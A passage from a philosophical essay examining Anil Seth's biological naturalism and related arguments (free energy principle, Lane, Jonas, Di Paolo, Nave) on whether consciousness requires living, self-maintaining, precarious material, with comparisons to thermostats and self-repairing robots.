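The experiments on hungry mice leave open whether metabolism is part of thinking or only regulates it. Seth believes it is part of what makes a brain conscious, and he calls it "myopic" to treat the living activity of neurons as a mere condition for running the right computation. He does not number his steps, but the core of his case goes roughly like this:

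1. Living things maintain themselves at every level down to the single cell, and neurons are no exception.
2. In a brain, therefore, no clear line divides the substrate from its functions.
3. Consciousness depends on functions of this kind, which do not come apart from the material that carries them out.
4. So the substrate matters for consciousness.

Seth concludes only that, without a clear boundary, it is harder to motivate the intuition that the substrate doesn't matter. He went a little further in a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life's Push Against Entropy*, where he suggested that a conscious system might have to care about its own persistence all the way down into its mechanisms, though he said he could not demonstrate this.

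Biological naturalism also needs more than the conclusion in step 4. The substrate could matter and silicon could still be one of the suitable materials, as Reichert points out in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*

### From perception to single cells

The argument's link to consciousness is predictive processing, a family of theories about perception. On these theories, the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals, predicts the signals that should follow, and corrects the guess when the prediction fails. Seth holds that what someone consciously perceives is the content of the brain's best guess.

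Seth extends this to the inside of the body. The brain also predicts signals about the heart, the blood and the gut, but more to control their condition than to find out what it is. A prediction can serve as a target, which the brain reaches by acting. When someone stands up, for example, their blood pressure rises briefly, which keeps them from fainting. Seth thinks emotions and moods are experiences based on predictions used for control. This would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas visual experiences are mostly of objects in space.

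So far this concerns whole animals regulating whole bodies. To reach single cells, Seth relies on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Let p(s) be the probability of a sensory state s according to an organism's model of itself and its surroundings. The surprisal of s is −ln p(s). It is about 0.7 for a state with a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a state with a probability of one in a hundred. An organism usually has no way to work out surprisal directly, but it could in principle keep track of a related quantity, the variational free energy:

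F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of s is from the best guess it could make. Since D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal, and an organism that keeps F low keeps surprisal low too. It can lower F by improving its guess, which shrinks D, or by acting to bring about more probable states. A fish's probable states are those of a fish in water, so a fish that keeps surprisal low in the long run stays in the water and alive.

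Seth suggests that a cell does something similar when it maintains its membrane and internal chemistry. He thinks minimizing free energy in metabolism and in perception may be the same thing in some physical sense, though he says researchers still dispute what the equivalence amounts to. If he is right, conscious perception is an elaborate form of what every cell does to keep existing.

### Weak and strong dependence on the substrate

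Consciousness could depend on its substrate to different degrees. In what Seth calls the weak version, it requires properties that only some materials can produce, such as electromagnetic fields, continuous change or exact timing. These properties differ from computations. In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, Seth notes that an algorithm would be the same whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two of its steps. In a brain, the length of the gap matters. The weak version still distinguishes function from substrate, though, because timing is not the same thing as the material that produces it.

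In the strong version, consciousness depends on the material itself. Seth offers two readings. In the first, the relevant functions include the material by definition, as digestion includes food. In the second, consciousness belongs directly to intrinsic properties of living matter, as Searle thought. Seth leans towards strong dependence but doesn't choose between the readings.

These versions support different requirements. Weak dependence supports none of the four by itself, because any material with the right fields and timing would work, living or not. Seth raises the possibility that only living systems can produce those fields and timing. If so, the living-parts requirement would hold in practice, because the fields and timing have to arise in the parts that do the thinking. It would no longer hold if an engineer found a nonliving material that could produce them.

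Strong dependence gives more direct support. If metabolism is part of the function that makes a state conscious, then upkeep and thought must affect each other, as the shared-process requirement says. If consciousness instead belongs to living matter as such, the thinking parts must be alive, but their upkeep need not affect their signals, which supports only the living-parts requirement.

Neither version requires the whole system to maintain itself. The other theme in Seth's work, the regulation of a body through feeling, supports the same-system requirement. He allows that one theme could be right without the other, since consciousness might be biological and yet need no body. He mentions brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown in a dish, as an interesting test.

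### How far down self-maintenance goes

Neurons maintain themselves, but it is an exaggeration to say that self-maintenance goes "all the way down", because it more or less stops at the cell. The receptor proteins in a synapse don't replace themselves, so the cell has to make new ones. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria but now depend on genes in the cell's nucleus for most of their proteins. Since self-maintenance in the brain also has a lower limit, Seth cannot object to a self-repairing machine merely because its parts below a certain size don't repair themselves. He could reply that the cell is a natural place to stop, which seems fair, but he would then need to explain what is special about cells.

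A cell with a nucleus can rearrange its own material structure in response to damage, food and other things that happen to it. In *Nano-intentionality* (2008), the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch regards this ability as a tiny, intrinsic form of goal-directedness. Neurons have it and the components of existing computers do not, and he proposes that it is necessary for building minds that can think about things. This would be a reason to require living parts, because each neuron would contribute a small purpose of its own as well as a signal. But liver cells also rearrange themselves, so the difference between a brain and a liver must come from how the cells work together, and it isn't obvious that this cooperation depends on their separate purposes. Fitch's proposal also concerns intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, whereas Seth's subject is experience.

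Michael Levin's laboratory has shown that some human windpipe cells, which normally stay in place, can assemble outside their usual setting into small moving clusters called anthrobots. Seth takes such creations as a sign of the rich potential of living material, though he admits that nothing yet connects them to consciousness. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on his article, however, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, along with unexpected abilities in very minimal systems, make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on the possible substrates of consciousness. Anthrobots alone don't support such a broad conclusion, because they consist entirely of living cells. They do suggest that a cell's abilities depend heavily on its surroundings, so it is risky to infer what a mind needs from where cells are ordinarily found.

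### Whether a line divides substrate from function

Engineers keep hardware and software separate so that one program can run on many machines. Brains don't need this separation, because no brain has to run another brain's software, and Seth argues that maintaining it also takes a lot of energy. He therefore expects brains to lack it. Several researchers have described how br
ain function might be inseparable from its material, and their accounts differ in how much they involve metabolism.

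Seth draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that evolution built mental functions on whatever physiology was already there, so they came to depend on it in many ways, some of which may look arbitrary. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a transmitter that diffuses freely through cell membranes and can affect nearby cells whether or not a synapse connects them. A circuit that copied only the brain's wiring would leave this influence out, and including it would require detecting the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. This is a serious practical obstacle to copying a brain in silicon, but it has little to do with self-maintenance, because nitric oxide would be just as hard to copy if neurons never repaired anything.

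Godfrey-Smith starts from metabolism. Inside a cell, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the forces on the cell's working parts are much stronger than the forces those parts can exert. The parts work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Godfrey-Smith uses this to answer Leibniz, who imagined walking inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another, and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to a cell would instead find a storm of charged molecules, and our intuitions about mills are a poor guide to what such a storm can produce. This is a good reply to Leibniz, but it doesn't show that the storm is necessary for perception, and Godfrey-Smith does not say that it is enough.

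At the scale of the whole brain, Godfrey-Smith is concerned with patterns that involve many cells at once. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith argues that electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing and metabolic constraints influence neural activity in ways that non-living parts would alter. Godfrey-Smith presents his doubts about minds in other materials as compatible with functionalism, because he still holds that what matters is what a system does, but thinks brains do more than their wiring diagrams show. In *Computation & Consciousness*, Ruffini objects that Godfrey-Smith's claim that consciousness is not computation rests on an ambiguity in the word "computation". A brain rhythm might also count as a computation if the definition is broad enough. Godfrey-Smith would then have to describe his view differently, but he would still have the same reason to doubt that a digital computer does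 what a brain does.

Milinkovic and Aru, in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, prefer to widen the definition of computation. They want to know what a cell, a neuron or a population of neurons can compute before anyone speculates about artificial consciousness. Their "biological computationalism" is meant as a middle position between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They emphasize that brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, and that activity at one scale depends on activity at the others. They trace this organization partly to the need to save energy. Metabolism then helps explain why brains came to compute as they do, but that doesn't make it part of the computation. A designer working under a strict energy limit might arrive at a similar organization in a machine that never repaired itself.

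Whether a line exists is partly an empirical question, and Seth proposes investigating it with measures of causal closure. A level of description is causally closed if intervening on the details beneath it adds nothing to what one can bring about at that level. Properly working computers are causally closed by design. Someone who knows the program and its input can predict the output, and knowing the voltage in each transistor would not improve the prediction. If the firing patterns of neurons were closed in the same way, nobody would need to know a neuron's ATP level to predict when it will fire. The ATP-sensitive potassium channel suggests that they sometimes would. Seth doesn't claim that these measures have already settled how far brains can be described without their finer details.

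Even a clear failure of closure would not be enough for Seth's argument. If a neuron's ATP level helps determine when it fires, a modeller can add the ATP level to the description of what the neuron does. The description becomes longer, perhaps much longer, but something else might still satisfy it. Dependence on physiology makes a function hard to copy. Seth would need a further argument to show that no other material could have it.

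He also relies too heavily on some evidence. He describes Chintaluri and Vogels as showing that some spikes protect neurons from reactive oxygen species, and infers that a neuron's spiking cannot be decoupled from its metabolism. But their proposal is still only a model, and even if it is right, it applies only to some spikes.

Reichert, who used to work in computational neuroscience, raises the simpler worry that perhaps only some of what happens in a brain matters for consciousness. A machine that couldn't reproduce a person's vision exactly might still have visual experience of its own. Cao and Godfrey-Smith give good reasons to doubt that anyone could make an exact functional copy of a human brain from other material. Those reasons count against consciousness in other kinds of system only if consciousness depends on the details that are hard to copy.

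### Lane's membranes and a robot's battery gauge

The biochemist Nick Lane has a more specific proposal about how upkeep and feeling are connected. A bacterium maintains a voltage across its cell membrane by pumping protons out, and the returning protons power the production of ATP, much as in a mitochondrion. The voltage therefore depends on how much fuel comes in, how fast the cell uses energy and whether the membrane is intact. According to Seth, Lane proposes that such electrical potentials give the bacterium an integrated readout of its condition in relation to its environment. The condition can be good or bad for the bacterium and is relevant to what it does next, so Lane sees the readout as a physical basis for feeling.

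An engineer could give a robot a similar response by other means. A gauge measures the battery's voltage, a converter turns the measurement into a number, and a program compares the number with a threshold. If the voltage is too low, the robot slows down and heads for its charger. The behaviour might resemble a starving bacterium's, but the causes differ. In *E. coli*, the protons that flow back across the membrane also turn the motors of the flagella, the filaments it swims with. When the potential falls, the motors slow down because they have less energy to run on. The change in the cell's metabolic state is itself the change in the material that acts, so nothing has to represent it.

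In the robot, a number represents the battery's charge, and that number can be wrong. If the gauge sticks at "full", the robot will keep going until the battery runs out. A programmer could also rewrite the rule so that the robot speeds up when the number falls. Misreading cannot occur in a bacterium's motor, because the potential drives the motor directly.

This difference is real, but it's hard to see how it could turn regulation into feeling. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. A digital thermostat measures the temperature and computes whether to turn on the heating. The temperature acts directly on the metal in the old thermostat, yet nobody thinks the old thermostat feels the cold more than the digital one does. The potential Lane describes is in some ways a better candidate for feeling than the metal strip, since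 it combines many influences and they concern the bacterium's own survival. But a program could also combine many readings about the condition of the machine it runs on. If directness makes the potential a feeling, Lane needs a reason that doesn't also apply to the old thermostat.

Brains also use indirect signals of the body's condition. Padamsey and colleagues gave underfed mice leptin, a hormone that normally indicates how much fat the body has, and it made their neurons precise again even though the mice hadn't regained their fat. A theory on which an animal can register its bodily condition only through direct change in the affected material would exclude some of the ways mammals do it.

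Lane thinks mitochondria have a similar role in complex animals. He argues that they generate surprisingly strong electromagnetic fields, which may influence synapses and firing, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that produce these fields. But mitochondria also make most of a neuron's ATP, so a drug that disrupted them might abolish consciousness by depriving neurons of energy. An experiment that favoured Lane's explanation would have to alter the fields without changing the ATP supply.

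Lane's view fits the shared-process requirement well, since metabolism generates the potential and the potential powers metabolism. It is harder to reconcile with the living-parts requirement, for the same reason that Maturana's view of bacteria is.

### Why living material should matter for consciousness

Most of the replies to Seth in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that deal with this argument grant him a good deal of biology and question what it has to do with consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post about the exchange, sets out a helpful reconstruction by the philosopher Leonard Dung:

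1. There is some feature F that only living systems can implement.
2. F is necessary for consciousness.

If both premises are true, only living systems can be conscious. Seth's candidates for F include self-production, the fields around mitochondria and mortal computation, which is inseparable from the hardware that performs it. Dung objects that Seth gives no reason to think any of his candidates is necessary for consciousness.

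Dung's version also shows that Seth faces a trade-off. He needs a single feature that satisfies both premises, but the features that fit one best tend to fit the other worst. Rebuilding one's own proteins is plausibly something only living systems do, but its connection with experience is obscure. Prediction has a much clearer connection with experience, but computers can do it.

Matthias Michel argues that biology, if anything, points away from Seth's conclusion, because so much living activity is unconscious. People digest food, fight infections and regulate their temperature without experiencing it, and they keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Sponges and yeast minimize free energy as well as we do. Fleming and Shea similarly want an explicit test of whether Seth's proposed features occur only when consciousness does or also accompany other cognitive capacities. Predictive processing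 may well occur throughout the nervous system, and self-production occurs in every organism.

These objections do not show that Seth is wrong. He claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, so he expects some living things to lack consciousness, just as oxygen can be present without fire. But Michel, Fleming and Shea point out that Seth lacks the kind of evidence needed to show necessity. Chemists know that fire needs oxygen because they can remove only the oxygen and watch the flame go out, whereas nobody has removed only self-maintenance to see whether consciousness stops.

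Seth points out that every known conscious being is alive, and he concludes that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism. That may be a fair comparison, but the observation is weak evidence that consciousness requires life. Every known conscious being also had ancestors, and few people would say that consciousness requires them.

The free energy principle was supposed to supply the missing connection by treating metabolism and perception as forms of one process. Godfrey-Smith welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks this part of it is probably a mistake. His example, in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), is a male funnel-web spider, who can spend years in his den ambushing prey. To mate, he has to go out, where he will meet many more surprises. Staying in another day always reduces surprise, but a male who always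 stays in leaves no offspring.

Seth had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same. The spider in the den is already maintaining his body well enough. In another example, corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea in one burst, and the timing determines whether these meet others of their kind. The coral never detects the result, so good timing cannot make its sensations more predictable. Genes for good timing do spread through the population over generations, but calling this "prediction" is a metaphor, and prediction in that sense places no constraint on what any individual does.

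Godfrey-Smith allows that predictive processing may explain how complex animals perceive, but he rejects the claim that everything an organism does serves prediction. Seth needs something close to that claim to extend his argument from conscious perception to the single cell. Seth also appeals to Landauer's principle from physics, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature). The principle connects inference with energy, but it applies to laptops as much as to brains, so it gives no reason to connect inference with life.

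Reichert asks why it should matter for consciousness that an animal's cells regenerate. Seth's most promising answer is that biology can explain what experience is like. On his account, fear feels bad because the brain is trying to control the condition of a body that could come to harm. This explanation goes beyond noting that brains are alive, but it relies only on the regulation of the body, and it would be the same if the neurons doing the regulating never replaced a protein. Seth accepts that a robot with energy needs and a structure to protect could have real homeostasis, meaning that it keeps its vital conditions within limits, without producing itself. If homeostasis explains why feelings are good or bad, the robot has what the explanation requires. A life-based theorist would have to add that regulation counts only in a body that builds itself, and even that would support at most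 the same-system requirement.

Seth also suggests that a formless feeling of simply being alive may lie beneath all other experience. Such a feeling would link consciousness to life through its content, but life need not be its cause. Someone in a stationary train can vividly feel that they are moving when the train alongside pulls out. Similarly, something might have the feeling of being alive without being alive, unless feeling itself requires life, which is the point at issue.

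Reichert also finds a tension in the scope of Seth's argument. Seth starts with perception in brains and extends the argument to every living cell. He doesn't want to say that every cell is conscious, so he then narrows it, suggesting that conscious organisms may be the ones that integrate many kinds of bodily and environmental signals in order to survive. If this integration separates conscious life from other life, it is the obvious candidate for what consciousness depends on, and discussing single cells has added little. Seth could reply that integration produces experience only in living material, but he would then face Reichert's question again.

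### One function in many materials, or a different function in each

Other critics doubt that the features Seth cites belong only to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, suspects that most of them are not unique to life and asks for a more explicit statement of the view. Schwitzgebel, replying to Seth, contends that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably are already. Desktop computers seem a poor example because they don't make their own components, but a robot that does is easy to describe.

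Whether such a robot would be a problem for Seth's view depends on what kind of thing self-maintenance is. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, reports that Ned Block frames the wider dispute as being about whether consciousness depends on a computational role or on the material that realizes it. Self-maintenance does not fit neatly into either category. It looks like a role because it is something a system does, but it is not a purely computational role because a system can only do it to actual material.

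In a coarse description, a system maintains itself if it uses energy and matter from outside to repair and replace its own parts. A bacterium does this, and so would a robot that smelted ore and made new circuits for itself. In a finer description, the bacterium folds proteins and patches a fatty membrane amid constant molecular collisions, and the robot would do neither. Seth cites a definition by the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, on which a function is multiply realizable if relevantly the same function can be performed in relevantly different ways. Whether the bacterium and the robot perform the same function in different ways depends on what "relevantly" means. We would need an account of why self-maintenance matters for consciousness to decide which similarities are relevant.

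Seth's comparison with digestion favours the coarse description. A simulated stomach digests nothing because digestion requires real food, but a glass vessel of acid and enzymes can break down a real meal. The definition of digestion doesn't specify what the apparatus is made of. Self-maintenance is similar, except that the apparatus works on itself. A program that simulates a cell mending its membrane does not mend a real one, but a metal machine that rebuilt itself would be maintaining itself. So systems made of different materials could share the function, but a mere simulation could not have it.

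This seems close to what Seth believes in his careful statements. He denies that life must be carbon-based, and says that life would still matter if finer-grained functions of other materials turned out to support metabolism and self-production. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, takes the same attitude, though its co-authors do not all share every view in it. It sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour through computation to the organism in its environment. It gives theories that stress the substrate no level of their own and treats them as constraints on which materials can realize the functions at the other levels.

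Godfrey-Smith expects physics and chemistry to show that few materials can maintain themselves. He cites the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann, who argues that molecular devices can run entirely by themselves only at the nanometre scale and in watery surroundings like those in cells. At that scale, molecules move without anything driving them, and chemical, electrical and kinetic energy readily turn into one another. Godfrey-Smith adds that no known metabolism is simple and that there may never have been a simple one. He concludes that life could hardly have begun among dry objects the size of familiar machines. He allows, however, that once life exists, it may be possible to build artefacts that get their energy and maintain themselves in other ways.

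The fine description would give Seth a stronger conclusion. If consciousness needs the particular things that cells do, then a robot that makes its own circuits is no better a candidate for consciousness than one with a bought chip. But as the blog post on his article points out, he would then have to explain why consciousness requires the biological version of self-maintenance rather than another. The coarse description avoids this problem, but it doesn't specify where in the system the maintenance must take place.

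Seth titled his response to the commentators *The Stuff Matters: Consciousness, computation, and biology*. On the coarse description, material does matter in one sense, because a system that maintains itself must have real material to maintain. A robot that rebuilds its limbs and casing around a fixed processor meets that requirement. To exclude that robot, Seth would have to show that what the processor is made of matters too.

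## The argument that a mind must have its own survival at stake

A robot that rebuilds its limbs around a fixed processor would fall apart if it stopped rebuilding them. Some theorists who tie mind to life care more about that risk than about what the processor is made of, because they think a mind's own survival must be at stake.

### From metabolism to concern

The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who set it out in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, an organism lasts by replacing its matter. It is free of any particular atoms but has to keep finding new ones, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". Because an organism can fail to find what it needs, he credited even simple organisms with a concern for their own existence.

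Tom Froese, in *Life is precious because it is precarious* (2017), turns this into an argument about meaning. In his view, life matters to an individual because the individual must constantly create the conditions of its own existence, and will die if it does not. Together with Thompson's view that living beings make sense of their surroundings, this suggests the following argument:

1. Things matter to a system only if its existence depends on its own activity.
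2. A mind requires that things matter to it.
3. So the existence of anything with a mind must depend on its own activity.

According to this argument, anything with a mind must be precarious. The neuroscientists Aru, Larkum and Shine similarly say that living systems have "skin in the game". People on life support also depend on the activity of others, which raises the question of how much a system must do for itself.

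This conclusion rules out lifeless minds only if nothing lifeless can be precarious. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) suggests that artificial agents could be precarious. On this proposal, an agent that drifted towards breakdown unless it acted would have the basis for a drive to keep itself intact.

The usual defence of the second premise is that goals have to start somewhere. People can describe almost anything as having a goal. A pendulum "seeks" its lowest point, but only in the description. Kathryn Nave (2022) argues in *Every body's gotta eat* that anyone who treats all goals as mere descriptions must eventually explain how the people describing them came to have goals of their own. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself whether or not anyone takes an interest in it, so she thinks goals start there. This is a good reason to look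 for goals that nobody assigned, but it doesn't show that survival must come first, because avoiding pain might be a goal in its own right.

The word "matters" can also change meaning during the argument. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without food, whereas a toothache matters because it hurts. The first premise is most plausible in the first sense, but a theory of consciousness needs the second. Thompson relies on the same distinction when he hesitates to say that every organism feels. Nave doubts that a bacterium can care whether it survives, and says only that it has something it could in principle learn to care about. Barrett questions whether precariousness gives a system any grounds to value itself positively. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about cognition than about consciousness.

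### Immortals and hunger strikers

In Greek myth, an eagle eats Prometheus's liver every day, which grows back every night because he is immortal. His survival is never at stake, yet people who hear the story assume he feels pain. Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose *Extended Life* (2009) develops the argument in most detail, writes that without precariousness life would not be life but "indifferent permanence". This describes what an immortal would be like if the argument were sound, but gives no separate reason to believe the argument.

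The myth of Prometheus does not prove that an immortal could feel, since people can imagine impossible things. But much still seems to matter to Prometheus, because he can be damaged without being destroyed. A defender of the argument could retreat to the claim that things matter to a system only if it can fare better or worse and its own activity affects how well it fares. This claim is easier to believe, but it no longer requires the system's survival to be at stake.

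A hunger striker can die, but she may care more about a political cause than about staying alive. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, offers a possible answer. He uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to bring about states in which it can keep maintaining itself, and he locates it below the level of a person's beliefs and desires. The hunger striker's body still burns fat and keeps her temperature steady, whatever she thinks about dying. So the first premise still holds, because she exists only through her body's activity. But self-concern in this sense doesn't explain why the cause matters to her, since the cause doesn't help maintain her metabolism.

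Jonas already thought survival was too narrow a standard for judging a life. In a passage Di Paolo quotes, he wrote that a feeling animal "strives to preserve itself as a feeling, not just a metabolizing entity". Di Paolo extends this idea to habits. Acting on a habit strengthens the patterns in the nervous system and body that produce it, and without practice the habit fades. A habit can therefore keep itself going while harming the body, as smoking does. Di Paolo also thinks people have a self that depends on language and other people, and the hunger striker's cause would belong to that self.

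This is a much better account of what people care about, but it weakens the connection with life because habits do not metabolize. Di Paolo accepts that a cognitive system need not produce itself, though he expects metabolism to support it.

### What self-production leaves out

Di Paolo also thinks that self-production is not enough for sense-making. Varela wanted to derive significance from self-production, and his favourite example was bacteria swimming towards sugar. For these bacteria, more sugar generally seems better than less. But as Maturana and Varela define self-production, a system either has it or lacks it, and Di Paolo objects that one cannot derive "better" from such a property.

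The definition also doesn't imply that a self-producing system will do anything about its future. It might have no way of responding to threats and happen to live where there are none. In Zeleny's computer model, for instance, the catalyst doesn't become more active when the membrane has a gap. A chemical version of the model would produce itself but have no way of avoiding danger.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) therefore added adaptivity as a further condition. Every organism can survive only within certain limits, such as a range of blood temperatures for a mammal. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish changes that move it toward a limit from those that move it away, and slow or reverse the dangerous ones before it crosses the limit.

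Suppose two dogs both have a body temperature of 40°C. One is in a parked car and getting hotter, while the other is in a river and cooling down. Both are alive and producing themselves, so self-production does not distinguish them. They differ in where their temperatures are heading, and the dog in the car responds to this by panting. For Di Paolo, sense-making is this ability to treat equally survivable situations differently according to where they lead, and cognition is sense-making in dealings with the environment. On this account, threats can be more or less serious, depending on how much time they leave and how much effort it takes to counter them.

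Precariousness and adaptivity can occur separately. A candle flame melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, so it depends on its own activity, but it does nothing to avoid a draught. A thermostat corrects changes in temperature, but it would go on existing if it stopped. Di Paolo holds that making sense of things requires both precariousness and adaptivity, so on his view neither the flame nor the thermostat does it.

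### A thermostat, a robot and a bacterium

Many machines regulate something, so the argument depends on what happens to a system when its regulation fails. The times in this table are rough because they vary with the house, battery, species and conditions.

| | Thermostat | Robot that must recharge | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Room temperature | Battery charge | Internal chemistry and energy supply |
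| Who set the target | Householder | Designer | Nobody |
| What fails without regulation | Control of the room's temperature | Movement and computation | Movement and repair, then the cell itself |
| How soon | Hours | Hours | Often days, sometimes much longer |
| Does restoring regulation or fuel undo the failure? | Yes | Yes | Only if the damage has not gone too far |

When a thermostat stops regulating, the room gets cold but the thermostat is unharmed. The robot depends on the battery charge it regulates, and it stops when the charge runs out. But its body stays intact, and someone can recharge it a week later. The body may eventually rust, but recharging would not have prevented that. A starving bacterium runs short of energy for repair, and its proteins and membrane deteriorate until it cannot recover. Of the three, only the bacterium keeps its own body in existence through its activity.

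How quickly something fails is a poor guide to what it has at stake, since the robot stops long before many bacteria would die. When food is short, some bacteria form endospores, dormant bodies that, as Nave notes, can persist for thousands of years. Alaskan wood frogs can spend up to seven months frozen solid. While dormant, these organisms are rather like a robot with a flat battery. A defender of the argument can say that nothing matters to them until they revive, which seems plausible.

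The table also shows that a designer chose the robot's target, which some people take as a sign that the goal isn't really the robot's own. Sims describes an agent that correctly identifies threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to keep them from damaging it. He also quotes the question "Whose goals?" from Man and Damasio, who have proposed building robots from soft materials.

But who set a goal is a separate question from whom it matters to. A bacterium that biologists designed from scratch would need food just as much as an evolved one does, and the evolved one didn't choose its needs either. The robot's designer chose the charge level at which it heads for its charger, but a flat battery would stop the robot whatever that level was. A designed goal can therefore matter as much as an evolved one if the same things depend on it. Sims himself says his approach places no actual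 biological requirements on AI, although machines may need processes that work in similar ways.

Dependence and regulation together are still not enough. Suppose someone connects a thermostat to a bomb that will explode if the room falls below 15°C. The thermostat's existence now depends on its own activity, which keeps the room above the fatal temperature. Yet the temperature seems to matter to it no more than before. An enactive theorist can fairly reply that the thermostat only prevents its destruction and does not produce itself, but then the argument needs self-production as well as risk.

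Engineers have also built robots that combine living and nonliving parts. Ieropoulos and Melhuish (2018), in *Energy and metabolism*, describe "SymBots", robots that run on electricity from living microbes. The robot feeds the microbes and removes their waste. If they stop generating electricity, the machinery only stops working, but the microbes would then presumably starve. The microbes, whose own existence is at stake, power the robot but do not control it.

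### A whole at risk with parts that last

Both premises of the argument are about a whole system, and a whole can be at risk even if some of its parts are not. A person has a life to lose even though their skeleton may last for centuries after they die. Similarly, a robot that failed to rebuild its body might leave a working processor behind. The argument as stated therefore supports only the same-system requirement.

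Someone might retrieve that processor, put it in a new body and find all its memories intact. Then the robot's body was at stake but its mind arguably was not. Froese describes an individual's existence as unique and irreplaceable, so he might want to exclude a mind that could change bodies. A theorist could do so by requiring that the mind itself be lost when the system fails.

Even that would not require living parts. Ordinary computer memory stores information as electric charge, which soon leaks away unless the hardware keeps refreshing it. A robot that kept its memories only in this form would lose them permanently soon after its battery ran down, though its chips would be undamaged.

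Di Paolo's definition of precariousness might seem to apply to a system's parts, because it concerns the processes that make up the system, each of which would run down without the others. He uses the definition to exclude self-sustaining patterns in an artificial neural network, because the network's update rules do not depend on the patterns. The rules built into a fixed processor do not depend on the robot's body either, so the processor may be only an outside condition for the body's self-maintenance.

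But a process is different from the material it takes place in. If the robot's body powers the processor, the processing stops when the body fails, even though the chip survives. The robot's thinking, considered as an activity, depends on the rest of the robot, and the definition seems to allow it. Di Paolo would resist asking which part thinks, because he holds that cognition has no location. He compares looking for it inside a system to inspecting a baby to find out whether she is a twin.

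The argument supports the living-parts requirement only with a further premise: *a thinking system has something at stake only if each part that does its thinking has something at stake for itself*. If Seth is right that self-maintenance reaches down to cells, neurons would meet this condition, but it would not follow that every mind must have parts that do.

The main proponents of the argument do not supply the premise. Jonas's feeling animal and Froese's individual are both wholes. Thompson moves further from a requirement on cells. In *Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the main developments in their tradition as extensions of the original theory of self-production, or perhaps departures from it. They base their approach on autonomy, which Di Paolo extends to networks of processes that do not produce molecules. These theorists also have good reason to avoid the premise.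 The molecules *E. coli* uses to detect sugar have nothing at stake for themselves, so the premise would exclude a standard example of sense-making.

### Nave on parts that fall apart

Nave comes closest to supplying a requirement on the parts. Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) criticizes the free energy principle and argues that living agents differ in kind from ordinary machines. In its introduction, quoted in Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), she writes that organisms are special because the structures that guide their flows of energy also depend on those flows.

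Her earlier thesis explains this with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and drawing on reserves, such as water stored above a power station in Wales. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to match supply to demand, it would shut down once its backup generators ran out. But its transistors and wires would remain, and it could resume work when the power returned. In a living cell, the enzymes and membrane themselves break down unless metabolism repairs or replaces them.

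Nave considers the usual enactive definition of autonomy too weak to separate organisms from machines. A power grid's control centre needs electricity from the grid, and the grid needs the centre's regulation, so their activities already depend on each other. In an organism, the parts' existence also depends on what they do.

Nave prefers the concept of closure of constraints, from the work of Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that directs a process, as an enzyme directs a chemical reaction. A system has closure if the processes its constraints direct also rebuild those constraints. A fixed processor directs the robot's behaviour, but nothing in the robot rebuilds it, so it would lie outside any closure that the rest of the robot achieved. If whatever thinks must lie inside the closure, Nave's view supports the maintained-parts requirement but not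 the living-parts requirement, because an enzyme can lie inside the closure without being alive.

It is less clear that the thinking parts must be inside the closure. In her thesis, Nave says that whether a predictive model is an agent with needs depends on whether it is "a vital constituent of an intrinsically unstable system". A fixed processor could be vital to a self-rebuilding body in the sense that the body would not last without it. Nave also cannot plausibly require every vital part to be inside the closure, because someone with a pacemaker still has a great deal to lose. She needs a reason why the thinking parts in particular must be unstable.

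Brains do have many unstable parts. In the interview, Nave describes the brain as constantly falling apart and rebuilding itself, and mentions the rapid turnover of synaptic structures. This fits the receptor proteins that neurons replace within weeks, though not the proteins that last for much of a mouse's life. But even complete turnover would not show that instability makes things matter to an animal, because an animal whose neurons never broke down would still starve if it stopped looking for food.

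Nave's best reply may be that a system with lasting parts has less to lose, because someone can always restart it. That is true of the control centre, whose parts all survive a blackout, but not of the self-rebuilding robot, whose body would be gone even if its processor still worked.

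## Computation that depends on its particular hardware

Engineers keep programs separate from the hardware that runs them, so a program copied from a wrecked robot's processor can run on another machine. A computation that could run on only one device would end with that device, and some researchers think the computations behind minds are like this. If they are right, thinking depends on its material more closely than computational functionalists usually suppose. That would still leave open whether the material must also maintain itself.

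### Why a program can move between machines

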